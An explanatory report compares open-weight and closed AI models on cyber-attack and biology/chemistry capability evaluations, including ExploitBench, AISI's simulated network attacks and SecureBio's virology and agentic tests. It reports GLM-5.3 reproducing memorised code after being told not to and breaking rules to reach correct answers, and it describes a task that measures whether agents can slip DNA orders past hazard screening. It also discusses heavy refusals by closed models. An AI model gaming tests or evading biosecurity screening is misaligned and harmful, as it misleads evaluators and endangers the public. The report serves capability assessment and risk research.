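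In 2025 AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed, although the 2026 figure is based on two models and AISI has not published the earlier results in detail. The four-month figure for GLM-5.2 has independent support from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which used different tasks and also put the model's cyber ability level with that of Opus 4.6.

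The comparison gives little information about the newest closed models. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether or when open-weight models will match them. The short tasks were also becoming too easy to measure such models. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's limited suite with only 2.5 million tokens per task.

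### Why long attacks show a larger gap

The short tasks are independent, so a failure lowers a model's score by at most one task in 70. The steps of The Last Ones mostly have to be done in order, so a model that cannot get past step 12 gets no credit for step 20, even if it could have done that step easily.

Small differences in reliability therefore compound over many steps, as in the earlier example of a ten-stage project. Suppose one model completes each step 96% of the time and another 99.3% of the time, and a run ends at the first failure. On separate one-step tasks, they would score almost the same. In a 32-step attack, the first would complete 17.5 steps on average and finish 27% of its runs, while the second would complete 28.6 steps on average and finish 80%.

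In practice, attack steps vary in difficulty, which probably widens the gap further. TechInformed notes that the later steps of The Last Ones require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that falls slightly short on ordinary tasks may fall much further short on these.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. This looks more like the effect of a particular obstacle than of small random errors, but AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for the next step or lost track of its plan. A run of 100 million tokens is far more than a model can process at once, so it has to continue from summaries of its earlier work. If a summary omits a password or address, the model could get stuck at a step it would otherwise complete.

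Failures by closed models can be equally ambiguous. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the network's ordinary office-computing section, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By May, a newer version of the model had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

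Evaluators could test whether GLM-5.2 lacked persistence or skill by starting it at step 12 with complete notes on the results of the first 11 steps. Carrying on would show that the problem was persistence, while stopping at once would show that it was skill. AISI reports no such experiment. The difference matters because outsiders might make up for poor persistence with better software around the model, such as a program that keeps an accurate record of passwords and progress, but missing skill is harder to supply that way.

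### Kimi K3 and the exploit ladder

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its weights were released, and updated their findings on 12 August. In this preliminary assessment, they ran only some of their usual tests, chiefly The Last Ones and ExploitBench, because of how K3 was hosted.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as success, although crashing a program is much easier than taking control of it. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the flawed version and the official fix, and has 300 turns to work with. An automatic grader checks for 16 abilities arranged in five tiers, from simply running the faulty code to "arbitrary code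 execution", which means making the target run whatever code the attacker chooses.

In May, Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 flaws. They gave each model three runs at each flaw and counted the best result. For four of the models, the table shows the number of flaws on which the model reached each stage.

| Stage | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | GLM 5.1 (open-weight) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Mythos Preview (closed) |
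|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 38 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 16 | 13 | 27 | 37 |
| Gained some control inside V8's protective barrier | 0 | 3 | 13 | 35 |
| Gained control beyond the barrier | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Open-weight and closed models look the same at the lowest stage, which Lee and Brumley regard as little more than reading the repair. They differ at higher stages. The two open-weight models could often trigger a flaw but rarely gained any control from it, while GPT-5.5 often gained some control but seldom got past the barrier.

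Two months later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that K3 earned 32% of the available credit on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and 76% for the leading US models. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

The result shows a large gap between K3 and the best closed models, but not between K3 and every closed model. None of the publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested in May, open or closed, achieved arbitrary code execution in the standard setup. GPT-5.5 did so once when they ran it in OpenAI's own coding program. As Shen (2026) pointed out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, the 76% is an average for models that the assessment does not name. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 57% for Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5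 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8. K3 was therefore 44 points behind the unnamed leaders, but about 25 behind Mythos Preview, 9 behind GPT-5.5 and 6 behind Claude Opus 4.8. Anyone could pay to use the last two. These smaller gaps are approximate because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint one, so something in the testing had changed.

### How far behind K3 was on The Last Ones

K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models. The joint assessment gives no time lag for this result, but one can be worked out from AISI's April test of Mythos Preview, in which Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. The figures are comparable because K3, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

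K3 was thus the first open-weight model known to have matched Opus 4.6 on this attack. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and K3 appeared on 16 July, a lag of about five months. The lag is 100 days if measured from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first closed model to do better than K3. Five months is the safer estimate, because one run raised K3's average considerably. If 17 is the mean number of steps completed over ten runs, and one run completed all 32, the other nine averaged about 15, slightly fewer than Opus 4.6.

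A five-month lag corresponded to a score gap of 11.5 steps, more than a third of the whole attack. The gap was this large because, since February, closed models had made some of the largest advances AISI had yet recorded.

K3's one complete run is the most worrying result in the assessment. It shows that the model could perform every step at least once, so its nine failures cannot all come from a missing skill. K3 lacked reliability. Mythos Preview had finished three of ten runs in April, and the most capable closed models have since finished six and seven. Ten runs are too few to measure K3's success rate well, and the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45%.

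An attacker who can try again may not need a model that succeeds reliably. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. This calculation assumes an unmonitored network like The Last Ones, which has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a monitored network, an early failed attempt could alert the security team and end the attack. UK AISI and CAISI therefore limit their conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks that the attacker can already access.

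### Whether the tests understate open-weight models

AISI acknowledges that its July study probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not look for the prompts, tools or settings that suit each model best. It is unclear whether doing so would remove much of the gap.

Refusals do not explain the gap. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks and the model refused none of them, although it did refuse most requests that stated a malicious purpose. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks either. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' external safeguards, so the comparison came close to measuring ability alone.

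The software that runs the model is a more serious concern, and Lee and Brumley tested its effect. They added automatic reminders telling a model to submit partial work, to consolidate once it had used three quarters of its turns, and to continue if it stopped early. With the reminders, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control rose from 13 to 22. Kimi K2.6 went from none to 3, GLM 5.1 stayed at 3, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. The same setup can therefore help one model and harm another. But no gain brought an open-weight model near Mythos Preview's 35, and CAISI was already using the reminders when it ran the benchmark on GLM-5.2. Running out of turns does not seem to be the main problem, since models stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left.

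Token limits could matter more on The Last Ones. AISI counts everything the model reads as well as everything it writes, whereas CAISI's budget for its own security puzzles gives total input only 2% of the weight of output. An agent normally rereads its history before each action, so a model with a history of 100,000 tokens uses about that many each time it acts, and 100 million tokens allow only about 1,000 actions. A wordier model builds up a longer history and gets fewer actions. K3 may therefore have run out of tokens when it could still have got further. The joint assessment reports how far K3 had got when it reached the limit, but not whether it was still making progress.

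*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly at AISI, examined how token limits affect closed models. On The Last Ones, three of the five models studied were still improving at 100 million tokens. On 71 short cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million, twenty times the limit in AISI's July comparison. Tests with low token limits therefore understate what models can do, but these results do not show that higher limits would close the gap. Newer models usually gained more from extra tokens, so raising the limit might even widen it. When AISI ran all 96 short tasks with 50 million tokens each, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as under the lower limit.

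Comparing models at equal token budgets also leaves out differences in price. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but this helps only if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds, and V4-Pro did poorly on this attack. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, V4-Pro did save money, costing $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

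Evidence from a hacking contest suggests that specialists can build a system that beats rivals around an open-weight model that trails on standard tests. Metz, in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, reported that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find weaknesses in live networks. Tenzai's own software and staff presumably contributed, so the win can't be used to rank the models.

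The small number of tests is a further weakness. AISI treats its simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, although results on its other ranges were broadly consistent with those on The Last Ones. CAISI's aggregate cyber score for K3 is weaker evidence still, because it rests on ExploitBench alone and every ExploitBench task concerns the same piece of browser software. A model that was poor at browser exploits but good at moving through company networks would get a misleadingly low score. The two raw results are better evidence about K3 than the aggregate, and in both K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the best closed models.

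### GLM-5.3 and later tests

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published its scores on the cyber benchmarks ExploitBench and CyberGym, but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model's safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with cyber skills close to those of the leading models would probably make the threat grow much faster.

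CAISI's parent institute put GLM-5.3's lag at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry found a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index. Both estimates are within the range that AISI gave for GLM-5.2.

The Straits Times also reported results from two companies that show the same contrast between short and long tasks. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Anthropic's own Mythos. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The evidence for the contrast is only suggestive, because the two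 comparisons used different closed models and Irregular's two sets of attacks were not identical. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how dangerous open-weight models appear. Still, if the 12% figure is sound, an open-weight model has come close to Mythos at developing exploits, a result that could not be predicted from AISI's July study.

High scores also call for caution, because Irregular found in separate tests that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, and reached correct answers by breaking the rules. Memorization can affect any benchmark built on public material. ExploitBench uses flaws that were already public, so a model might recall part of a published solution instead of working it out.

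An open-weight model scored highest in one recent test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a comparison that A Security, an Israeli company, released in November. The company planted 14 flaws in each of a set of new web applications and ran each model inside its own system of four cooperating agents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is open-weight, found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3, also open-weight, and Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash found 86%, and the other closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better. Those percentages correspond to 13 and 12 of the 14 flaws, so the top three models differ by at most one flaw. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, against at least $9.54 for the closed models, although these figures leave out much of the cost of a full scan.

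A Security's test does not contradict the government results, because it gave every model the same 100 leads to follow and its system did much of the planning. That removes the part of a long attack where open-weight models have done worst. The test included closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. If the closed models ran with their normal safeguards, refusals may have lowered their scores. Still, the test suggests that the gap may already have disappeared for finding common flaws in web applications when the model has good software around it.

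Defended networks are the largest remaining unknown. In December AISI reported on "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with hardened security and no deliberately planted way in for attackers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its research systems in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond. A configuration mistake also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. AISI nevertheless describes the results as the minimum the two models can do, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI plans to test models from other companies.

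Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre used an open-weight lag of four to six months to predict that models comparable to GPT-6 Astra would probably become openly available during 2027. Astra dates from September 2026, so that lag would put a comparable open model between January and March. The forecast depends on open-weight developers taking about as long to match Astra as they took to match earlier models. K3 was still five steps behind Mythos Preview on The Last Ones 100 days after Mythos Preview came out, which casts doubt on the forecast, but GLM-5.3's exploit results a month later make it more plausible.

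## The gap in biology and chemistry

Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to have published a biology or chemistry study like AISI's cyber comparison, which gave open-weight and closed models the same practical tests. People sometimes cite a general figure instead. For example, *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a newsletter issue largely about AI and biological risk, opened with Epoch AI's figure of a four-month lag, which comes from general benchmarks.

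The best available evidence comes from two sets of results that share several tests. In April 2026 SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, examined OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 shortly before its release. In November the AI company Reflection published the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives scores for 13 open-weight models, including its new model, Beam. The results suggest that the best open-weight models now answer written questions about laboratory work roughly as well as GPT-5.5 did. The evidence about autonomous work is much weaker, and the results don't show how large the gap is in chemistry.

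### Questions about hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cyber. It tests knowledge that is closely related to dangerous work or needed for it, but excludes anything its writers considered too sensitive to publish. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

WMDP was useful when models differed widely in what they knew, but it is now a poor way to look for a gap in biology. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI found that eight AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, relied mainly on three tests for biological risk: WMDP, LAB-Bench (which covers biological sequences, protocols and research tools) and a virology test from SecureBio. WMDP and LAB-Bench were "now largely saturated", according to Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026). Similar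 scores on either test therefore no longer show that two models have equal knowledge. WMDP's questions are also public, so models may have memorised some of the answers.

The way a comparison is set up can also hide a gap. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Kimi K3's dual-use knowledge in two configurations. In one, Moonshot hosted the model with reasoning on and a content filter active. In the other, another company hosted the official weights with reasoning off and no filter. Reasoning tends to raise scores and a filter tends to lower them, so the test could not show which of the two caused a difference between the configurations. The comparison models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of them was the best closed model in August 2026, so even a clear win over all three would not show how far K3 is from the best closed models.

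### Laboratory troubleshooting

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closer to measuring what a person needs to know in the lab. Its questions are about virology experiments, often ones that have gone wrong, and many require hands-on knowledge. The test covers methods with both beneficial and harmful uses but leaves out overtly hazardous material.

Each VCT question presents four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. With five statements, a random selection is right about 3% of the time, so a score of 50% on VCT is a much stronger result than 50% on WMDP. This marking also helps explain why expert virologists score only 22.1%, even on questions in their own specialties, and it turns a modest advantage on single statements into a large one on the test. If judgments are independent, someone who is right about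 each of five statements 75% of the time gets the whole question right only 24% of the time, while someone who is right about each 88% of the time gets it right 53% of the time.

SecureBio built two more tests with the same design. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse. A fourth test, World-Class Biology (WCB), requires written answers to research problems that only a few specialists could solve.

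| Test | Human experts | GPT-5.5 (closed, tested in April) | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Best of the 13 open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1% with images, 21.1% text only | 52.0% with images | 50.5% text only | GLM-5.2, 56.4% text only |
| MBCT | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% | Kimi K3, 59.3% |
| HPCT | 31% | 64.7% | 60.0% | Beam, 61.0% |
| WCB | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% | Kimi K3, 47.9% |

The human figures are only reference points, because experts usually answered selected questions matched to their fields, while the models answered every question.

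The VCT scores for GLM-5.2 (56.4%) and GPT-5.5 (52.0%) are not directly comparable because the models took different tests. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 the full set of 322 questions, many of which include images. Reflection gave GLM-5.2 the 107 text-only questions from a version released in July, after GPT-5.5's test, and left out the 172 that require images. The scores are therefore not evidence that GLM-5.2 had overtaken GPT-5.5 in virology. The text-only questions also don't test whether open-weight models can recognise a problem from a photograph of a dish or a gel, which is how many problems first appear in a laboratory.

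MBCT provides the cleanest comparison because Reflection used 200 questions that SecureBio had released in August 2025, so GPT-5.5 probably answered the same ones in April 2026. Kimi K3 came out 12 weeks after GPT-5.5 and scored 3 points higher. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.8 Max scored 59%, slightly below K3. On this one test, open-weight models seem to have caught up with GPT-5.5 in about three months.

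By November, more than six months after GPT-5.5's release, none of the 13 open-weight models had reached its score on HPCT or WCB. The closest fell short by about 4 points on HPCT and 5 on WCB. But Reflection used a July release of HPCT, so some questions may have changed since SecureBio tested GPT-5.5. The 96 WCB questions are probably the same, but the markers were different. Reflection had three open-weight models (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b) mark each answer against an expert's rubric and took the majority verdict. A stricter or more lenient marker could easily move a score by 5 points.

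All of these differences are also small for tests of this length. SecureBio reports an error of only ±0.2 points for GPT-5.5's HPCT score, but that covers only how much the score varies when the model answers the same questions again, not how much it would vary with a different set of questions. The error from the choice of questions is roughly 5 points for a model that gets about 60% of 100 questions right, and about 3.5 points for the 200 questions of MBCT. The error in the difference between two models is smaller if they tend to fail on the same questions, but K3's lead on MBCT and its shortfalls on HPCT and WCB could all be chance. These tests could have detected a gap of 15 points, but they cannot distinguish a gap of 4 points from no gap.

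Choosing the best of 13 scores on each test also makes open-weight models look slightly better than they are, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. At the top of the HPCT table, Beam, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max all scored between 60% and 61%, so their order means little.

Both evaluators made a reasonable effort to draw out what the models knew. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. Reflection ran every test three times at each model's highest reasoning effort, allowing up to 65,536 tokens per answer in a single turn without tools. Neither gave the models extra training in biology, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss, so the scores are a lower bound on what someone with the weights could achieve. Reflection has an interest in showing that Beam adds little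 to what people can already download, but it reported that Beam came first on HPCT, which goes against that interest.

The order of the models was clearer in April, when SecureBio ran its comparison itself. No open-weight model in it matched GPT-5.5 on any of the four tests. GPT-5.5 had the highest score on VCT, and the few models that beat it on any of the other three tests were closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. By November, open-weight models had closed most or all of the gap to GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 was no longer the strongest closed model, and neither set of results covers Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the gap to the best closed models of late 2026 could be considerably larger than the table suggests.

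SecureBio now runs all models in identical configurations for a public dashboard and combines their results in a Bio Capabilities Index, which it says uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index. A lag calculated from this index would be a better measure because it would avoid the differences in versions and markers that complicate any comparison between the April and November results.

For some purposes, the gap between open and closed models matters less than their lead over human experts. Even the weakest of the 13 open-weight models scored 48.3% on HPCT and 43.2% on MBCT, well above the reference figures for experts. A beginner who can't consult a virologist can already download a model that does better than virologists on written questions of this kind. These scores don't show whether the model would help the beginner do anything in a laboratory.

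### Autonomous tasks in biology

ABC-Bench, also from SecureBio, requires a model to work as an agent entirely on a computer, writing code and using biological software over many steps. Two of its tasks appear in both the April and November results.

In the Fragment Design task, the agent plans how to order a DNA sequence in pieces that can later be joined. Three open-weight models (GLM-5.2, Inkling 1T and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) succeeded in every completed attempt, and 11 of the 13 models solved all ten sequences at least once in three tries. The task is therefore now too easy to show a gap between the best open-weight and closed models.

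Models still score differently on the Screening Evasion task, which measures whether an agent could get an order past software that checks DNA sequences for known hazards. Kimi K3 led with an average of 46.2%, while Beam averaged 27.9%. When Reflection counted only each model's best attempt at each sequence, Beam's score rose to 51.6%, fifth among the 13. Like K3 on AISI's simulated network, Beam could do the work sometimes but not reliably. The average understates how useful such a model is to someone who can recognise a good attempt, though a beginner probably can't.

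GPT-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.4 on every ABC-Bench task but did not get the best score on any. Its results cannot be compared with Reflection's to calculate a gap, because on the screening task Reflection gave its agents web search and used its own jury of models to grade the attempts. The task also has only ten sequences, and GPT-5.5 partly or fully refused 23% of its attempts at it.

Refusals also prevented a comparison on ABLE, another SecureBio test, which has nine tasks in using specialised AI tools for protein design. GPT-5.5 refused so often on most of them that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its ability. In many cases, though, the model declined, offered a safer alternative and then continued, sometimes finishing the original task. On one task, it stated a refusal in every run but still earned credit.

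Evidence on autonomous biology is thus much thinner than on cyber. Biology has no counterpart to The Last Ones, the cyber test on which open-weight models fell further behind closed models as the work got longer. The ABC-Bench tasks are short by comparison, so they cannot show whether the gap also widens on longer work in biology.

### Refusals distort the comparison

Evaluators could mostly get past refusals in cyber, but closed models refuse more in biology. How an evaluator counts those refusals can create or remove a measured gap.

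In SecureBio's tests on WCB, for example, GPT-5.2, an older closed model, refused about 16% of the questions and got 56.2% of the others right. If refusals count as failures, its score falls to about 47%, close to Kimi K3's 47.9%. If refusals are left out, GPT-5.2 leads by about 8 points. Had it answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from about 47%, with all the refused questions wrong, to about 63%, with all of them right.

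Leaving refusals out usually measures capability better, but it means that the two models are scored on different questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the HPCT questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the test. Its score on the few it answered reveals little about how it would do on the rest, particularly if it refused the most specialised questions. Refusals also affect Reflection's figures for open-weight models. On VCT, MBCT and HPCT, Reflection marked refusals as wrong answers and did not count them separately, so a cautious model such as gpt-oss-120b may know more than its score indicates.

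SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark tests which requests a model is willing to answer. It contains 398 requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse and 144 ordinary scientific questions that it should answer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 open-weight and closed models. The most cautious refused nearly all of the 398 requests, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

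Reflection later reported higher refusal rates for three open-weight models: 77.1% for Meta's Muse Glimmer, 64.6% for Beam and 61.3% for gpt-oss-120b. The other ten had rates of at most 35.9%. gpt-oss-120b dates from 2025, so either SecureBio did not include it or the two evaluators classified the same kind of answer differently. Reflection also counts an answer as a refusal when the model replaces the requested information with general background or a safer alternative, so the classification is not obvious.

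These results measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, not whether its answers would help someone cause harm. In Reflection's version of BioTIER, any answer that engages with the substance of a request counts as a non-refusal, even if it is incomplete or wrong. A model that confidently answered every dangerous request with nonsense would therefore get the worst possible safety score, though its answers would help nobody. Similarly, if a chatbot answers alarming questions but no specialist checks the answers, that shows only that its safeguards failed. To find out whether the answers would help, experts would need to mark them, preferably without knowing which model wrote each one, and compare them with what a search engine returns.

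Willingness still matters, because an open-weight model that knows as much as GPT-5.5 but refuses less often gives a malicious user more help.

### Chemistry

Most of the evidence on "biological and chemical" capability is about biology. All the SecureBio tests above are biological. OpenAI treats the two fields as one category and tests mainly biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, also reports a single milestone for "Chemistry & biology", which is that models had begun to outperform people with doctorates on questions, protocols and troubleshooting. That finding compares models with people, so it doesn't show how far open-weight models trail closed ones in chemistry.

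The *Beam Model Technical Report* does report chemistry separately. Reflection tested the 13 open-weight models on the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP. GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, GLM-5.2 77.5% and Kimi K3 77.0%. Beam scored 62.4%, and the weakest model 58.6%. With 408 questions, the standard error is about 2 points for each model, so the differences among the top three could be due to chance, but their lead over Beam on this test is too large for that.

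Reflection gave each model the question and the four options, then recorded which letter the model assigned the highest probability as the next piece of text, without having it write an answer. Refusals therefore cannot lower the scores, but the models also cannot work through a problem before answering, so the scores may understate what reasoning models can do. This could explain why none of the 13 models came near 100% on a benchmark that Epoch AI's researchers consider largely saturated.

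The method also makes comparison with closed models difficult because it requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which anyone can get from released weights but which developers of closed models often do not provide. If an evaluator instead let a closed model reason and write out its answer, and it scored 90%, nobody could tell how much of its 12-point lead over GLM-5.3 came from knowledge rather than reasoning. A fair test would let all the models reason.

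Even among open-weight models, biology scores do not reliably predict chemistry scores. Beam had the highest score of the 13 on the human-pathogen questions, but it trailed GLM-5.3 by almost 16 points on the chemistry questions. The two tests also differ in format, so the contrast may exaggerate the difference in knowledge. It is still a good reason not to assume that a lag measured in biology also holds in chemistry.

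Concordia AI tracks biological and chemical risks separately, along with cyber and loss-of-control risks, in models from 15 Chinese and Western developers. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest risk index rose by 38% in biology and 17% in chemistry over the year to the third quarter of 2025. In July 2026 Concordia AI launched a second version of its monitoring platform, and its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Because the highest index covers only the single riskiest model, it shows a trend but not how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The change of version may also account for part of the later rise.

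No public test seems to compare open-weight and closed models on practical chemistry, such as working out why a synthesis failed or how to purify a product without the usual equipment. CAISI's two science tests do not cover this because they measure only general scientific reasoning and knowledge. No published evidence supports an estimate in months of how far open-weight models trail in chemistry, and claims that they have caught up "in biology and chemistry" usually rest on evidence from biology alone.

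### What people manage to do with a model's help

Even if better tests established that an open-weight model and a closed one were equal in virology knowledge, they might not give people equal help. The most informative evidence on this comes from a randomised trial that did not include an open-weight model.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks in a real laboratory. The tasks were safe stand-ins for steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do them. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 76 people could use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google,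 all closed, with the safety classifiers off.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). A panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The models of the time already outscored experts on written biology tests, including VCT, and those scores alone might have suggested a large benefit.

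The trial found some signs that AI helped. On the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI mildly reducing the chance of success and with AI more than doubling it.

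The main result is weak evidence in either direction because there were only nine completions in total. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Its records of how people used the models are more useful here, because they suggest why a model's test score can differ from how much it helps in practice. The expert-written questions in VCT already contain the details that a novice would have to notice and describe. Two models with the same score may differ a lot in how well they handle a vague question, and a beginner may get much more help from a model that first replies with a question, such as "What colour is the liquid?", than from one that replies with a guess.

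On the cloning task, the models in the trial often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The AI group submitted its first orders for materials sooner than the internet group, but its orders were correct no more often. An expert would have caught many of these mistakes. If two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, the one that flags its uncertain answers is more useful to a novice, but exact-match marking gives both the same score. SecureBio's specialists noticed that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined to guess a name or reference, unlike earlier models they had assessed. None of the comparisons with open-weight models measures how often models do this.

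Much of the difficulty also came from things that none of the models could supply in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping declined between the second week and the eighth. If the obstacle is manual skill, an open-weight model that trails by several points on a written test may give as little help as the closed model. How two models compare on a test can therefore differ from how they compare in the help they give.

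A trial that directly compared an open-weight model with a closed one would have to be very large. Even on the cell-culture task, where success was common and the benefit of AI looked greatest, researchers would need roughly 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two models. That is ten times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The estimate assumes that closed models raise success from 55.3% to 68.8%, as they did in the trial, and that an open-weight model gives half that benefit. For the full sequence of tasks, which few people finish, researchers would need far more participants. A direct measurement of the gap in uplift is therefore unlikely soon, and a small trial that found no difference would be only weak evidence that the models give equal uplift.

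Reflection ran a small trial of this kind with two open-weight models. Twenty people without a scientific education each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. They did no laboratory work, and an expert marked the plans. The K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

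Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but a trial of 20 people is too small to show that. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot measure uplift over other resources. A biosecurity specialist would want to know whether the one high score came from the model, an unusually able participant or luck. If one user in ten could score that high with K3, a group of ten would include no such user about a third of the time.

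Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, doubt that the need for practical skill is much of a barrier. They warn that safety assessments that rely on it, and on inadequate benchmarks, may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case is evidence that an outsider can acquire such skills, and so is the trial, in which five novices with only the internet completed the core tasks. But one determined person's success doesn't show how often people fail or how much a model would change the odds, and a comparison of two models would need both.

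The trial's models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial did not cover acquiring materials, and its participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI. Better models, better tools for them and more experienced users could all increase the benefit.

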